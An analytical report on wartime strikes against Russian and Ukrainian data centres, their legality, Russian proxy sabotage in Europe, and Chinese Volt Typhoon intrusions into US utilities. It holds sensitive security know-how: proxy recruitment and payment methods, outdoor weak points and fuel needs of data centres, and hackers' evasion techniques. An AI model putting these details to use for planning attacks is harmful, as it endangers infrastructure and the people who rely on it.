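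Russian companies can still import them indirectly. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT specialist quoted in Teodoreanu's *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia* (2026), said this is expensive and requires finding a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions. Chinese chips are another possibility, but Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* reports that Sberbank's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, called the dominance of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, an even bigger obstacle. Much of the world's AI software is written for CUDA, so a company that switches to another maker's chips also has to adapt its programs.

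Sanctions therefore make every processor Russia loses harder to replace. An American company that lost a few thousand chips from 2020 would probably replace them with better ones, but Yandex may find them almost impossible to replace in the short term. Sberbank estimates that Russian models are up to nine months behind the world's leaders, though this may understate the gap. Destroying the supercomputers could widen it, but Mint's *Decoded*, which summarises an analysis by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

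### Backups at home and abroad

When MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre in an attack, only about one client in twenty suffered any disruption. The company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to cover for its Ukrainian servers. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for Scientific American, that this had meant roughly doubling its available capacity.

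Other Ukrainian companies also had backups elsewhere. After the strikes of 25 September, Datagroup and Cosmonova said their customers' data was safe. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova warned that temporary disruptions were possible. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so the loss of one building rarely cuts off more than a small part of the country. Some Ukrainian data was already stored abroad before September. According to Infobae, AWS stores more than 15 petabytes for over 60 Ukrainian organisations.

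Russia's digital services are more concentrated than Ukraine's. Yandex handles about 70% of Russian internet searches, and its cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. The company hasn't said how many of them the strikes affected, so the share can't be compared with MiroHost's one in twenty. The reported outages affected banks, supermarkets, TikTok in Russia, and some users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia.

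Some customers could not use their backups. The founder of Pulse, a dating app with 8,000 users, could not reach his reserve database because it was also in Yandex Cloud. Yandex later advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, and arranged for three competitors, including VK Cloud, to host them. A week after the Vladimir strike, Ukraine hit a VK site. It isn't clear whether that site served VK's cloud customers, but switching providers gave limited protection because they were all in range of the same drones. Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

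Russian law makes it harder to follow MiroHost's example. Since 2015, companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to keep it in databases inside Russia. Infobae reports that pro-Kremlin military bloggers blamed the 2019 "sovereign internet" act for making it difficult to build reserves abroad during the war. That act mainly gives the state control over how internet traffic travels, so the 2015 rule probably restricts storage more directly. A foreign host would also have to accept a Russian customer and the risk of sanctions.

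For an AI company, backup storage is easier to arrange than spare computing capacity. A copy of a model's weights isn't a customer database, so the rule on personal data would not obviously prevent Yandex from keeping one abroad. Yandex would still need processors to run the model, and many more to continue training it. MiroHost could double its capacity by reserving ordinary servers in neighbouring countries, but it would be far more expensive to double a scarce training cluster and leave half of it idle in case of war.

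Many cloud customers elsewhere also go without a second region. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers offer ways to spread work across regions, but many clients ignore them because of cost and technical complexity. He said they could survive an attack "in theory", but in practice much of what they run could not.

Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests building screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and hanging nets to hinder aerial surveillance. But Olshansky says a data centre's fire-suppression systems can't cope with a direct hit by a missile or drone, and he considers deep underground sites unrealistic. Ukrainian officials disagree with him on the last point and say they are moving some equipment underground.

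### The claim about Russian bots

After the Yandex strikes, users of the social network X reported a sudden fall in posts from automated accounts, including some that supported Donald Trump or the German far-right party AfD. President Zelensky said the strikes had reduced such activity, and the claim spread in the press, for example in the headline of Collins (2026), *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*.

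The BBC asked specialist researchers about Zelensky's claim and found no support for it. dTeam, a group that monitors pro-Russian bot networks, had detected no change in traffic from the accounts it follows, according to Infobae. Zelensky's office then said he had been describing the general atmosphere on social media, not a measurable drop.

dTeam's evidence is stronger than that of the X users. It compared the activity of the same known accounts before and after the strikes, while the users reported an impression after hearing news that would lead them to expect a change. dTeam could have missed bots it had never identified, but if the strikes had silenced Russian bots on the scale the headline suggests, some of the known accounts should have gone quiet. There is also no obvious reason why the bots would depend on Yandex, because an operator can run accounts on X from servers in almost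 any country.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main legal rule comes from the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. An attacker may strike an object only if it is a military objective. To qualify, the object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

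Kubo Mačák, an expert in the law of war quoted by mitk.am, says there may be grounds for treating a data centre as a military objective if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools. Running troll accounts or bot farms that interfere in foreign elections would not be enough. So even if the claim about Russian bots had been true, it would not have made Yandex's data centres lawful targets.

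Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions. The rule of proportionality also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

In a hypothetical data centre with 1,000 racks of servers, 20 run software that directs artillery and 980 serve hospitals, shops and banks. The artillery software makes an effective contribution to military action, which on a common reading is enough for the whole building to pass the first test. The second test is harder to meet if the army can move its software to another site within minutes, because destroying the building would then gain the attacker very little. The attacker must also weigh that small gain against possible deaths in or near the building and foreseeable harm further away, such as a hospital losing its records.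 Lawyers disagree about how far the mere loss of a digital service counts as harm, but the loss of a service that warns people of incoming missiles seems to be one of the clearer cases.

Backups therefore weaken the legal case for an attack as well as its effect. If the data centres Russia struck in Kyiv did process intelligence for the army, they could pass the first test, though Russia has not published evidence for its claims about the individual sites. But Ukrainian officials reported no harm to military communications, and many services continued elsewhere. The legality of an attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on its result. After several strikes with no visible military effect, however, a commander has less reason to expect one from the next.

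Joseph Jarnecki, a senior research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told mitk.am's source that the strikes probably violated international humanitarian law. Zelensky's explanation for the Yandex strikes is one reason to agree. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, pointing to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so if Yandex's data centres were civilian, Russia's earlier attacks did not make them lawful targets.

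The strike at Sasovo has the strongest case for legality, because the Yandex site there is inside a machine-tool plant that Britain sanctioned in 2024 over its links with Russia's defence sector. A factory that supplies an army is a much more familiar military objective than a cloud data centre. Antoniuk notes that it was unclear whether Ukraine meant to hit the plant, the data centre or both. If Ukraine aimed at the plant, the harm to Yandex's customers would be incidental, and the legal question would be whether that harm was excessive.

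Any defence of the strikes at Kaluga and Vladimir has to rely on military use of Yandex's computing. Mitk.am describes the attacks as intended to disrupt services for military planning and communications, which would be a valid aim if Ukraine knew that these sites provided such services. Ukraine has not shown publicly that they did. The planned centre at Balakovo is an even more doubtful target. It is meant to host GosTekh, a digital platform for the Russian government. The law counts an object's intended future use, but government use is not necessarily military.

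The United States holds that a state may attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic ones. On that view, Yandex's importance to the Russian economy would help to justify an attack. Most states do not accept this view. The historian Phillips O'Brien predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that states will come to consider data centres effective and legitimate targets. He may well be right, but that would not make a particular strike lawful.

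The same tests apply to Iran's strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* accepts that attacking a data centre with both civilian and military users can make strategic sense. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, states the legal tests fairly and concludes that the strikes were justified because the data centres supported American military operations. It doesn't identify any operation that the damaged buildings supported. Moving the relevant American military data to the Gulf would have needed special authorisation, and the experts cited by Georgia Tech knew of none. The public evidence doesn't show that the strikes met the tests, though Iran might have had secret intelligence that did.

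### Open attacks without a demand

Attribution is straightforward because Russia's defence ministry acknowledged its strikes and Zelensky acknowledged Ukraine's. Ukraine's military did not comment at first on the Sasovo strike, so the government could briefly have denied it. A private arms maker, Fire Point, later announced the Balakovo strike. A state could in principle use such a company to distance itself from an attack, but Ukraine had already claimed the campaign.

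Neither side attached a demand to its strikes. Russia's look like an attempt to wear down Ukraine's economy, and the New York Times called the exchange a new front in the economic war, according to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*. A senior official familiar with the Ukrainian operation told mitk.am's source that Ukraine wanted to show Russia it could respond in kind. If Ukraine also meant to make Russia stop, it had not succeeded by 19 October, when a Russian missile destroyed Datagroup's data centre.

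It is harder to say whether Ukraine was aiming at AI. Newsbeast reports that Reuters thought the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, and the list of sites gives this some support. Ukraine hit both places that reportedly housed Yandex's supercomputers, and then the planned site of what was to be Russia's largest supercomputer. But Yandex has few data centres. Someone who chose three of them at random would hit both supercomputer sites 30% of the time if there are five, or 20% if there are six. Ukraine presumably didn't choose at random, but an attacker seeking the most disruption would prefer large sites, where a company is also likely to put its supercomputers.

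Ukraine's other targets suggest a wider economic campaign. It had been attacking warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon since the summer, and in October it also hit VK. Zelensky spoke of retaliation for attacks on data centres, not of AI. Damage to Russian AI may have been a side benefit or one of several reasons for choosing these sites. The same question does not arise for the Russian strikes on Kyiv, because the known victims were internet providers and hosting companies, and no report connects them with training AI models.

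## Russian sabotage by proxies in Europe, and whether it reaches data centres

Russia struck Kyiv's data centres openly. Elsewhere in Europe, governments blame its intelligence services for fires, parcel bombs and railway explosions, but Russia denies any involvement. Most of the people who carry out these attacks are proxies. Sabotage of this kind could hit a data centre in a country at peace, where a missile strike might start a war. The targets so far include arms factories, railways and satellite ground stations, but there is no good public evidence of an attack on a data centre.

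### How a proxy operation works

Russia now relies largely on people for hire, rather than its own intelligence officers, to carry out hybrid attacks in Europe. Dragonfly, a risk-intelligence firm, estimates that intelligence officers carried out 64% of Russian hybrid incidents in Europe before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Between 2022 and 2025, European governments expelled more than 600 intelligence officers who were working as diplomats, according to UA.News' *Attacks on Starlink and the Involvement of Criminal Elements*.

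An operation usually starts online, with a handler in Russia or Belarus looking for recruits on Telegram, sometimes through channels disguised as job boards, as The Cipher Brief describes. Many recruits have criminal records or need money. Those who never meet the handler can give the police little more than an account name. Estonian officials say Russian services also recruit at the border and inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Meeting in person is riskier for Russia because the recruit may have seen an officer's face.

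The first job is often a test, such as photographing a building or starting a small fire. The handler learns whether the recruit will follow orders, and if the test is a crime, the recruit has a reason to avoid the police.

The handler can divide a larger attack among several people. One photographs the site, another buys the materials, a third delivers a package and a fourth carries out the attack. None of them needs to know who ordered the operation or what it is for. The handler pays in cryptocurrency or through informal cash services. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, points out that this money moves much faster than legal cooperation between countries.

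An Estonian court case involved several of these steps. In January 2025 Ivan Chihaial, a Moldovan citizen, set fire to a food shop in Osula as a test for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. His next target was Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"), a restaurant in Tallinn. He took along a cousin of the same name, who did not know the GRU was involved. At both places the attackers broke a window and used petrol. The cousins left Estonia after the second fire, but police caught them in Italy. In July 2025 the court sentenced Chihaial to six and a half years in prison. His cousin received two and a half years, of which he had to serve six months, according to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus*.

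The two fires seemed unrelated at first. A foreign state had no obvious reason to burn a food shop in Osula, so an investigator looking at that fire alone would probably have suspected an ordinary crime. The restaurant's name made a political motive for the other fire much easier to see.

Using parcels keeps the attacker even farther from the damage, because delivery companies carry them the rest of the way. In March 2025 two parcels containing GPS trackers left Cologne for Ukraine. Investigators concluded that the senders wanted to learn the route and find places where a later parcel could explode or catch fire. In August 2026 a German court sentenced one Ukrainian citizen to a year and three months in prison. It acquitted two others for lack of evidence that they had understood the operation's real purpose. Keeping couriers ignorant protects the people giving the orders and may also make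 the couriers hard to convict.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, divides the people who carry out these operations into three groups, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. The largest group consists of unskilled recruits, often criminals or vulnerable people. A smaller but growing group can handle more complex attacks, including ones with homemade bombs. The third group, Russian officers, carries out the most skilled operations, against the most important targets.

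### Three counts that disagree

New figures from three separate counts appeared between 24 and 26 November 2026. The counts differ in what they include and in how much evidence of a Russian link they require.

| Count | Period | Link to Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS | October 2025 to September 2026 | A credible link, at least in the 2025 edition | Sabotage up 16% in a year |
| Associated Press | Since 24 February 2022 | Western officials consider Russia responsible | More than 210 incidents |
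| Dragonfly | January to August 2026 | A potential link | 194 incidents, up 62% in a year |

Counts of Russian sabotage depend heavily on the method used. IISS recorded more than 30 suspected Russian sabotage operations in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Russian sabotage attacks surged across Europe in 2024*, while Dragonfly recorded 177 incidents that year. An even narrower count in Small Wars Journal (2025) found four cases of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, whereas Dragonfly's figures imply about 120 incidents in the first eight months of that year.

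Dragonfly's total includes military drones that strayed from the war in Ukraine. They account for more than a third of its incidents in 2026, or at least 65 if the share refers to the full 194. Letting a drone cross into Romania during an attack on a Ukrainian port may be reckless, but it is very different from paying someone to burn down a factory. Without the drones, fewer than 130 incidents would remain, compared with a total of 120 in 2025. That earlier total presumably included some stray drones too, so the other incidents probably still increased, but perhaps by much less than 62%.

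IISS's percentages suggest a total of about 89 incidents in the latest year, when 14 arson attacks made up 16% of incidents and 11 attacks with explosives made up 12%. They suggest a total of around 100 in the previous year, when seven arson attacks made up 7% and four attacks with explosives made up 4%. The number of incidents therefore fell slightly while sabotage increased. Eska's *Rosyjski sabotaż w Europie. Niemcy i Polska są głównymi celami ataków* also reports a small overall fall, and UA.News adds that reconnaissance incidents fell by 49%. Hindustan Times' *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe* puts the rise in sabotage at 14%, but the basis for that figure is unclear.

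The increase in arson and explosives attacks is probably the most important of these changes. IISS counted 25 such attacks in the latest year, up from 11 the year before. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of at least 25 of the 36 attacks falling in the second year would be about one in 70. That calculation overstates the evidence for an increase because it treats each attack as independent, when one network can carry out several. The increase is probably real, but the numbers are small enough that one group of arsonists could visibly change them.

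The Associated Press publishes a running total of incidents linked to Russia, including espionage and cyberattacks as well as sabotage. *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (Redstall, 2025) put the total at 145 in December 2025. It has since grown by at least 65, but some of the additions may be older incidents that officials linked to Russia only later. Yearly changes are harder to judge because the total is cumulative.

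Sources differ on whether to count some incidents as Russian sabotage. Dragonfly lists explosions at arms plants in Italy and Bulgaria among suspected Russian attacks. UNN's *Russia intensifies its "gray zone" war against Europe* describes what appear to be the same incidents, but reports that Italian authorities found no evidence of Russian sabotage and that Bulgarian officials considered the evidence of foreign interference insufficient. The 2025 IISS dataset gave every incident a confidence level and excluded fires without a credible Russian link, such as those at arms plants in Wales and Germany.

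A fourth, similarly cautious count comes from *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. It added 41 incidents to an earlier list, bringing the total to 151 across the EU over four years. By comparison, German security agencies recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in Germany in 2025 alone. Many of those cases may have had nothing to do with Russia, and others may be Russian operations that investigators could not trace.

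Russia denies the whole campaign. In September 2026 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected European accusations that Russia was waging a hybrid war. *Sabotaje și operațiuni de destabilizare în Europa* (Buș, 2026) reports that in November Russia also rejected Estonia's claim that the GRU had ordered an arson attack on a drone maker, and threatened to retaliate when Estonia announced that it would close its land border crossings. A blanket denial is weak evidence about any single case, because Russia would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible.

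### Looking for data centres

The published accounts of the three counts name no data centre, cloud company or AI laboratory among the victims. IISS puts 28% of the latest year's incidents in the military-industrial sector, 22% in transport and 7% in energy. The remaining 43% fall outside these sectors and could include an attack on a data centre. Dragonfly also lists the defence industry (20 incidents) and transport networks (14) as prominent targets.

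A serious fire at a European data centre would be hard to keep out of the news, so the absence of recorded cases is fairly good evidence that sabotage on that scale has not happened, or at least that officials have not recognised it as Russian. It is much weaker evidence that no one is preparing for sabotage, because someone who photographs a data centre's fence and sends the pictures over Telegram may leave nothing for researchers to count.

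Security services have warned mainly of attacks on companies that help Ukraine. On 24 November 2026 the National Protective Security Authority, part of Britain's domestic security service MI5, and the Ministry of Defence publicly warned firms providing "material support" to Ukraine's armed forces that Russia might target them, usually through proxies and simple methods such as arson. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, ministers were also privately briefing the heads of defence and critical infrastructure companies. Britain has treated data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so their operators may have been included.

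According to Buș, the alert also covers firms that support Ukraine indirectly through the supply chain. A cloud or AI company that supplies Ukraine's forces could therefore be covered, but it would be a target because of its connection to Ukraine, not because of its work on AI.

Denmark's intelligence agency warned in early September that Russia was actively preparing acts of sabotage, according to Euronews' *Denmark's intelligence agency warns Russia 'actively' preparing acts of sabotage* (2026). This is stronger than saying Russia could carry out attacks, because it implies intelligence about plans. But the warning is of little use to a data centre owner who doesn't know which kinds of site are in danger.

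Britain's *National Security Strategy 2025* mentions data centres. *Securing Low-Carbon AI* (2025), by the risk consultancy Kroll, warns that relying on them will make the country more vulnerable to cyberattack. Cyberattack is a separate danger from arson, but the same document predicts more use of criminals as proxies and expects critical infrastructure to remain a target.

### The fires at Starlink stations

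The known attacks most similar to an attack on a data centre were on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* lists three arson attacks on Starlink infrastructure in 2026, in Poland on 23 September, Bulgaria on 9 October and Lithuania on 18 October.

Prosecutors have given an account of the Bulgarian attack. Two German men, both 19, entered the country by car from Serbia at 5.37 pm and told border guards they were tourists. At about 10.25 pm, wearing masks and gloves, they set fire to eight antennas at a satellite station near Sofia. They were back across the border by 11.55 pm. The fire destroyed three antennas and damaged the other five. A court has ordered their arrest, but German authorities do not know where they are.

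If that account is right, two teenagers disabled part of an international communications network in an evening. Satellite stations and data centres both keep expensive equipment outdoors, where an intruder can reach it without entering the building. At a data centre, this can include transformers, generators and cooling units. The Polish fire reached the Starlink station's power supply and backup generator, the same systems a data centre would need after losing its grid connection.

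The Polish government says it has no doubt that Russian intelligence was involved. The Bulgarian case had only reached the charging stage, and the charges do not establish who ordered the fire. Starlink's military use in Ukraine makes Russia a natural suspect, but it also makes these stations different from most data centres. A data centre that runs Ukrainian battlefield software would resemble these stations more than one that trains a commercial chatbot.

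### Attacks through the power grid

A saboteur could also try to disrupt a data centre by attacking its electricity supply. On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked Polish wind and solar farms, an industrial company and a plant supplying heat to almost 500,000 customers. Polish authorities linked the attack to groups associated with Russian intelligence and concluded that it was meant to destroy systems. Buș reports that the attack disrupted communications between some renewable sites and grid operators, but nobody lost power. The attackers had prepared for a long time, as Chinese hackers appear to have done inside American utilities.

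Physical attacks on the grid are simpler, and many kinds of people can carry them out. In January 2026 arsonists damaged electricity cables in Berlin and cut power to tens of thousands of households. A far-left group claimed responsibility, though a Russian proxy would have been a reasonable suspect because the Russian campaign usually uses arson and targets Germany most often. Kroll attributes fires at substations near Nice and Cannes in May 2025 to single-issue groups.

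A claim of responsibility can be false, as some of Iran's claims about Amazon's data centres may have been, and a Russian agency could write one in another group's name. That possibility alone is no reason to blame Russia for the Berlin arson. Investigators would need evidence connecting the arsonists to a handler, such as messages or a payment. The target and method are not enough, because a far-left group and a hired proxy can both burn a cable for different reasons.

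A successful attack on the grid might not stop a data centre. When a fire put the North Hyde substation in London out of action in March 2025, Heathrow Airport closed, but the data centres connected to the same substation stayed online. According to Kroll, data centres' built-in protection means that an attacker gains little from a single act of sabotage.

When grid power fails, batteries take over at once. They typically last five to fifteen minutes, and diesel generators normally start and take over the load in less than one. Many operators store enough fuel for one or two days, and deliveries can extend that for as long as tankers keep arriving and the generators don't break down.

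Large AI sites need a great deal of fuel to run on diesel generators. A big generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 25,000 litres an hour, or 1.2 million litres for two days. After that, it would need a 35,000-litre tanker about every 84 minutes. At its estimated peak of 1,240 megawatts, the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana would need nearly nine such tankers an hour if it ran on diesel alone. An operator might reasonably decide to protect only part of a site that large, and would probably prioritise model serving over training.

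A long national blackout would be much more serious for a data centre than the loss of one substation. Britain's risk register assumes that the grid could restart within seven days of a total failure. A 100-megawatt site with two days of fuel would need another 3 million litres, about 86 tankers, to run for seven days. Hospitals and telephone networks would compete for the same deliveries. Many of the data centre's users would also have no power, so a model still running there might have few people to serve.

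An arsonist inside a data centre's fence could do more damage than one at a distant substation, because the backup generators would be within reach too. Burning the site's own transformers could also cause a much longer outage than cutting a cable in the street. If replacing them took months, a few days of generator fuel would be little help.

### An anchor in the Baltic

On Christmas Day 2024 the Estlink power cable between Finland and Estonia failed. Finnish investigators suspected that the tanker Eagle S had cut it by dragging its anchor. StratNews Global's *Russia's Expanding Sabotage Threatens Europe* repeats the belief that the ship belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against the captain and two officers because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction. The ruling did not settle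 whether anyone had meant to cut the cable or whether Russia had ordered it.

In the Estonian fires, the petrol at least showed that the damage was deliberate. Even that was uncertain in the cable cases, because a ship's anchor can damage a cable through bad seamanship as well as sabotage. Tracking data may place a ship above a broken cable, but it doesn't show what the captain intended. This ambiguity suits a state that wants to hide its role, but it also means investigators should be careful not to assume that every dragged anchor is sabotage.

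Losing a data cable would affect model serving more than training, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside one site, while users may be in another country. Networks can usually send users' requests by another route, perhaps more slowly. Kroll notes that undersea cables often break by accident, and the industry has built spare routes for that reason. Like Amazon's availability zones, spare routes give much less protection against an attacker who chooses several to cut at once.

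IISS researchers noted that incidents in the Baltic fell after NATO began air and sea patrols in an operation called Baltic Sentry. The patrols may have deterred attacks, but reporting delays or a Russian decision to hold back during talks with the United States could also explain the fall.

### A campaign to reduce support for Ukraine

The evidence that Russia is behind the wider campaign is strong, but the evidence in individual cases varies greatly. An Estonian court tied Chihaial's fires to the GRU. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* reports that Dylan Earl was sentenced to 17 years after admitting that he set fire to a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine, as part of a planned campaign for Russia. The evidence is weaker in cases like a September 2026 fire in Munich near the headquarters of the defence technology company Rohde & Schwarz. Police arrested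 two Bulgarian citizens, but Jauns.lv notes that nobody has proved a link to Moscow.

Most of these attacks are deniable operations on the American scale of deniability. Russia must expect European governments to blame it, but it can still reject the accusation and make a joint response harder to agree on. That protection may be weakening. *The Danger of Standing Still* (Burchell, 2026) describes the campaign as increasingly frequent, physical and overt. The German government publicly blamed Russia within weeks of police finding a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026.

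The attackers usually make no explicit demand, but arms makers, rail operators and warehouse owners that supply Ukraine can infer from the choice of targets that they would be safer if they stopped. According to intelligence sources cited by The Brussels Times, a plot can frighten companies away from Ukrainian contracts even if nobody carries it out. Protecting staff and sites is also expensive. A government can pass much of that cost on to taxpayers, but a small drone company may turn down the contract instead.

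IISS finds that the campaign has so far failed to achieve its strategic purpose. Military aid to Ukraine continues, and European defence spending rose by 12.6% in 2025. It is harder to know how many companies have quietly decided against working with Ukraine.

There is no sign that AI infrastructure is a target in its own right. Russia already has people in Europe who can burn outdoor equipment, so the lack of attacks on data centres probably reflects its priorities more than its capabilities. Those priorities could change quickly if European data centres became as important to Ukraine's war effort as Starlink.

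## Chinese intrusions into American utilities and networks

American agencies say a Chinese state group has hidden for years in the networks of power, water and transport systems. The group is best known as Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for it. No public report links it to a power cut or any other loss of service. The agencies worry that it is pre-positioning, or securing access now so that China could cause such losses in a future crisis, most likely over Taiwan.

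### How the intruders stayed hidden

The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, published it in February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in four allied countries.

The intruders first study an organisation's network and its IT staff. They usually get in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and then look for an administrator's password. They use it to copy the database of scrambled passwords for everyone on the network, and try to unscramble them on their own machines. If they succeed, they can log in as ordinary employees.

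After that, the group rarely installs malicious programs, so antivirus software has little to find. It mostly uses the administrative tools already on the victim's computers, a practice called living off the land. It deletes selected records of its activity, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours.

Finding intruders by looking for unusual logins is hard because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a utility has 2,000 legitimate logins a day and its monitoring software wrongly flags one in 200 of them. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If an intruder logs in 12 times a year and the software flags every one, staff still have to check about 300 false alarms for each real one.

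The group also hides where it is connecting from by passing its traffic through hacked home and office routers. The FBI disrupted one such network in December 2023. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group had already begun using another method, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. For each operation, the hackers build a new chain of compromised devices, sometimes in less than two minutes. Sessions average about four hours. A chain can have up to six stages, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*. By the time a utility receives a list of suspicious addresses, the hackers may no longer be using any of them.

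By early 2024, US agencies had seen signs that the group had used these methods to keep its access to some victims for at least five years.

### A small utility in Massachusetts

The best-documented victim is Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. The intruders entered its network in February 2023 and stayed for more than 300 days, according to CyberInsider. The FBI alerted the utility that November. *Dark Reading* reported that the intruders had exploited a firewall vulnerability that was already a year old.

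Dragos, a security company that was installing monitoring equipment at the utility, helped to remove the intruders (Dragos, 2025). It found that they had been collecting data on the utility's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The compromised information included no sensitive customer data.

Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure* repeats a report that they had access to the control network, while MITRE says the utility's separation of its networks kept them out of it. Dragos describes activity "close to" the control systems, which fits MITRE's version better. Its case study also advertises the product that detected the intruders, so Dragos had little reason to understate their access.

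CISA notes that some victims are small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important locations, which may explain why a foreign power would target two small towns. But the hackers may have entered Littleton simply because its firewall was out of date.

### Why agencies suspect preparation for disruption

According to CISA, Volt Typhoon did very little after getting in except explore the network and keep its stolen passwords current, whereas spies seeking documents usually choose victims that have interesting ones and copy them. The group probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years. It also looked for routes from office computers to control systems. In one confirmed case, it reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second.

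This pattern led the US agencies to conclude with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. Earlier, in May 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was developing ways to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

There is stronger evidence of a desire to be able to disrupt these systems than of a decision to disrupt them. Armed forces prepare many attacks they never carry out. CISA makes this distinction, saying only that it is concerned the group could use its access in a crisis.

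In a press report reposted by SoylentNews, Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon was still breaking into American electric, oil and gas companies in 2025. He said the data it took had no value as intellectual property and was useful only for disrupting or destroying the sites. That is a strong argument against commercial espionage as the motive, but a military analyst might want the same data just to understand how the American grid works.

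### Whether the access persists

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks, TechRadar reported. Officials have sounded less confident in 2026. In January CISA's acting director told Congress that China's strategy was built around pre-positioning, according to IANS's *China remains most persistent cyber threat to American civilian infrastructure*. In April Sutton (2026), a Pentagon cyber official, gave a House committee a similar account and pointed to Volt Typhoon's persistence.

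Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, warned in March that hackers had probably already penetrated infrastructure networks and were waiting (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He was speaking of adversaries in general and named no utility. He was most worried about small rural utilities that supply military bases and have one person working on IT.

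Lumen's findings in October support what the officials said in 2026. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims since late 2023, including water, energy and transport organisations, but also universities and IT firms. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities and utilities have also been affected.

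Walter may have been right about the intrusions her agency had found. But the group had been using Silent Train since late 2023 and kept using it after she spoke, so the campaign as a whole had not failed. This does not show that the hackers are inside any particular utility today, and Lumen warns that its observations are not a complete count.

### An indirect admission in Geneva

China publicly denies responsibility. When the FBI's then director described the campaign to Congress, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. The counter-accusation could well be true, but it has no bearing on who broke into Littleton. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*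 notes that Chinese officials have at other times blamed a criminal group.

Chinese officials reportedly took a different position in private. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024 with the outgoing Biden administration, a Chinese delegation had linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission.

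The Geneva account is weaker than headlines such as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* suggest. The Journal relied on unnamed people, and later articles in other outlets repeat its account without confirming it. The case that China is responsible rests mainly on the joint assessment by American and allied agencies, which have published far more about the group's methods than about how they tied it to Beijing. That assessment is still strong evidence, and the Geneva account adds a little to it.

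The meeting matters more for coercion. Hackers who reveal their access to make a threat risk losing that access. The Geneva remarks, if the Americans understood them correctly, avoided much of this problem. The United States had already exposed the campaign, so the Chinese officials could hint at its purpose without revealing any networks the Americans had not yet found.

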